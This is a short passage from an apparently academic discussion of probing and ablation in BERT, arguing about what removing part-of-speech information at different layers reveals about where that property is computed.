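Poor recovery after late removal shows only that the remaining layers don't recompute the property, not that upper layers create it. Suppose layer 1 computes part of speech and the residual connections carry it unchanged to layer 12. Deleting it at layer 10 would remove it for good unless layer 11 or 12 computed it again. In BERT, the upper layers can't be the main source of part-of-speech information for visible words, since that information is readable with over 80% accuracy at every layer.

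To find which layer a property comes from, an experimenter would have to remove what each layer adds to the vector, rather than all of the property that the vector contains. If part of speech stayed readable after removing only layer 10's addition, but became unreadable at the layers just above layer 1 after removing layer 1's addition, layer 1 would be the more likely source.

The lower layers may still be important even when later layers recover a property that was removed early, because the edit deletes only that property and leaves most of the lower layers' other work in place. For instance, they may already have combined the pieces of a split word or added information from its neighbours, and a later layer might need both to work out the word's part of speech. Skipping the lower layers would remove this work too, so recovery might fail.

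A layer can also seem unimportant because other layers can do the same job. For example, when Lasri and colleagues cut the masked verb's attention to its subject in a single layer, agreement hardly changed.
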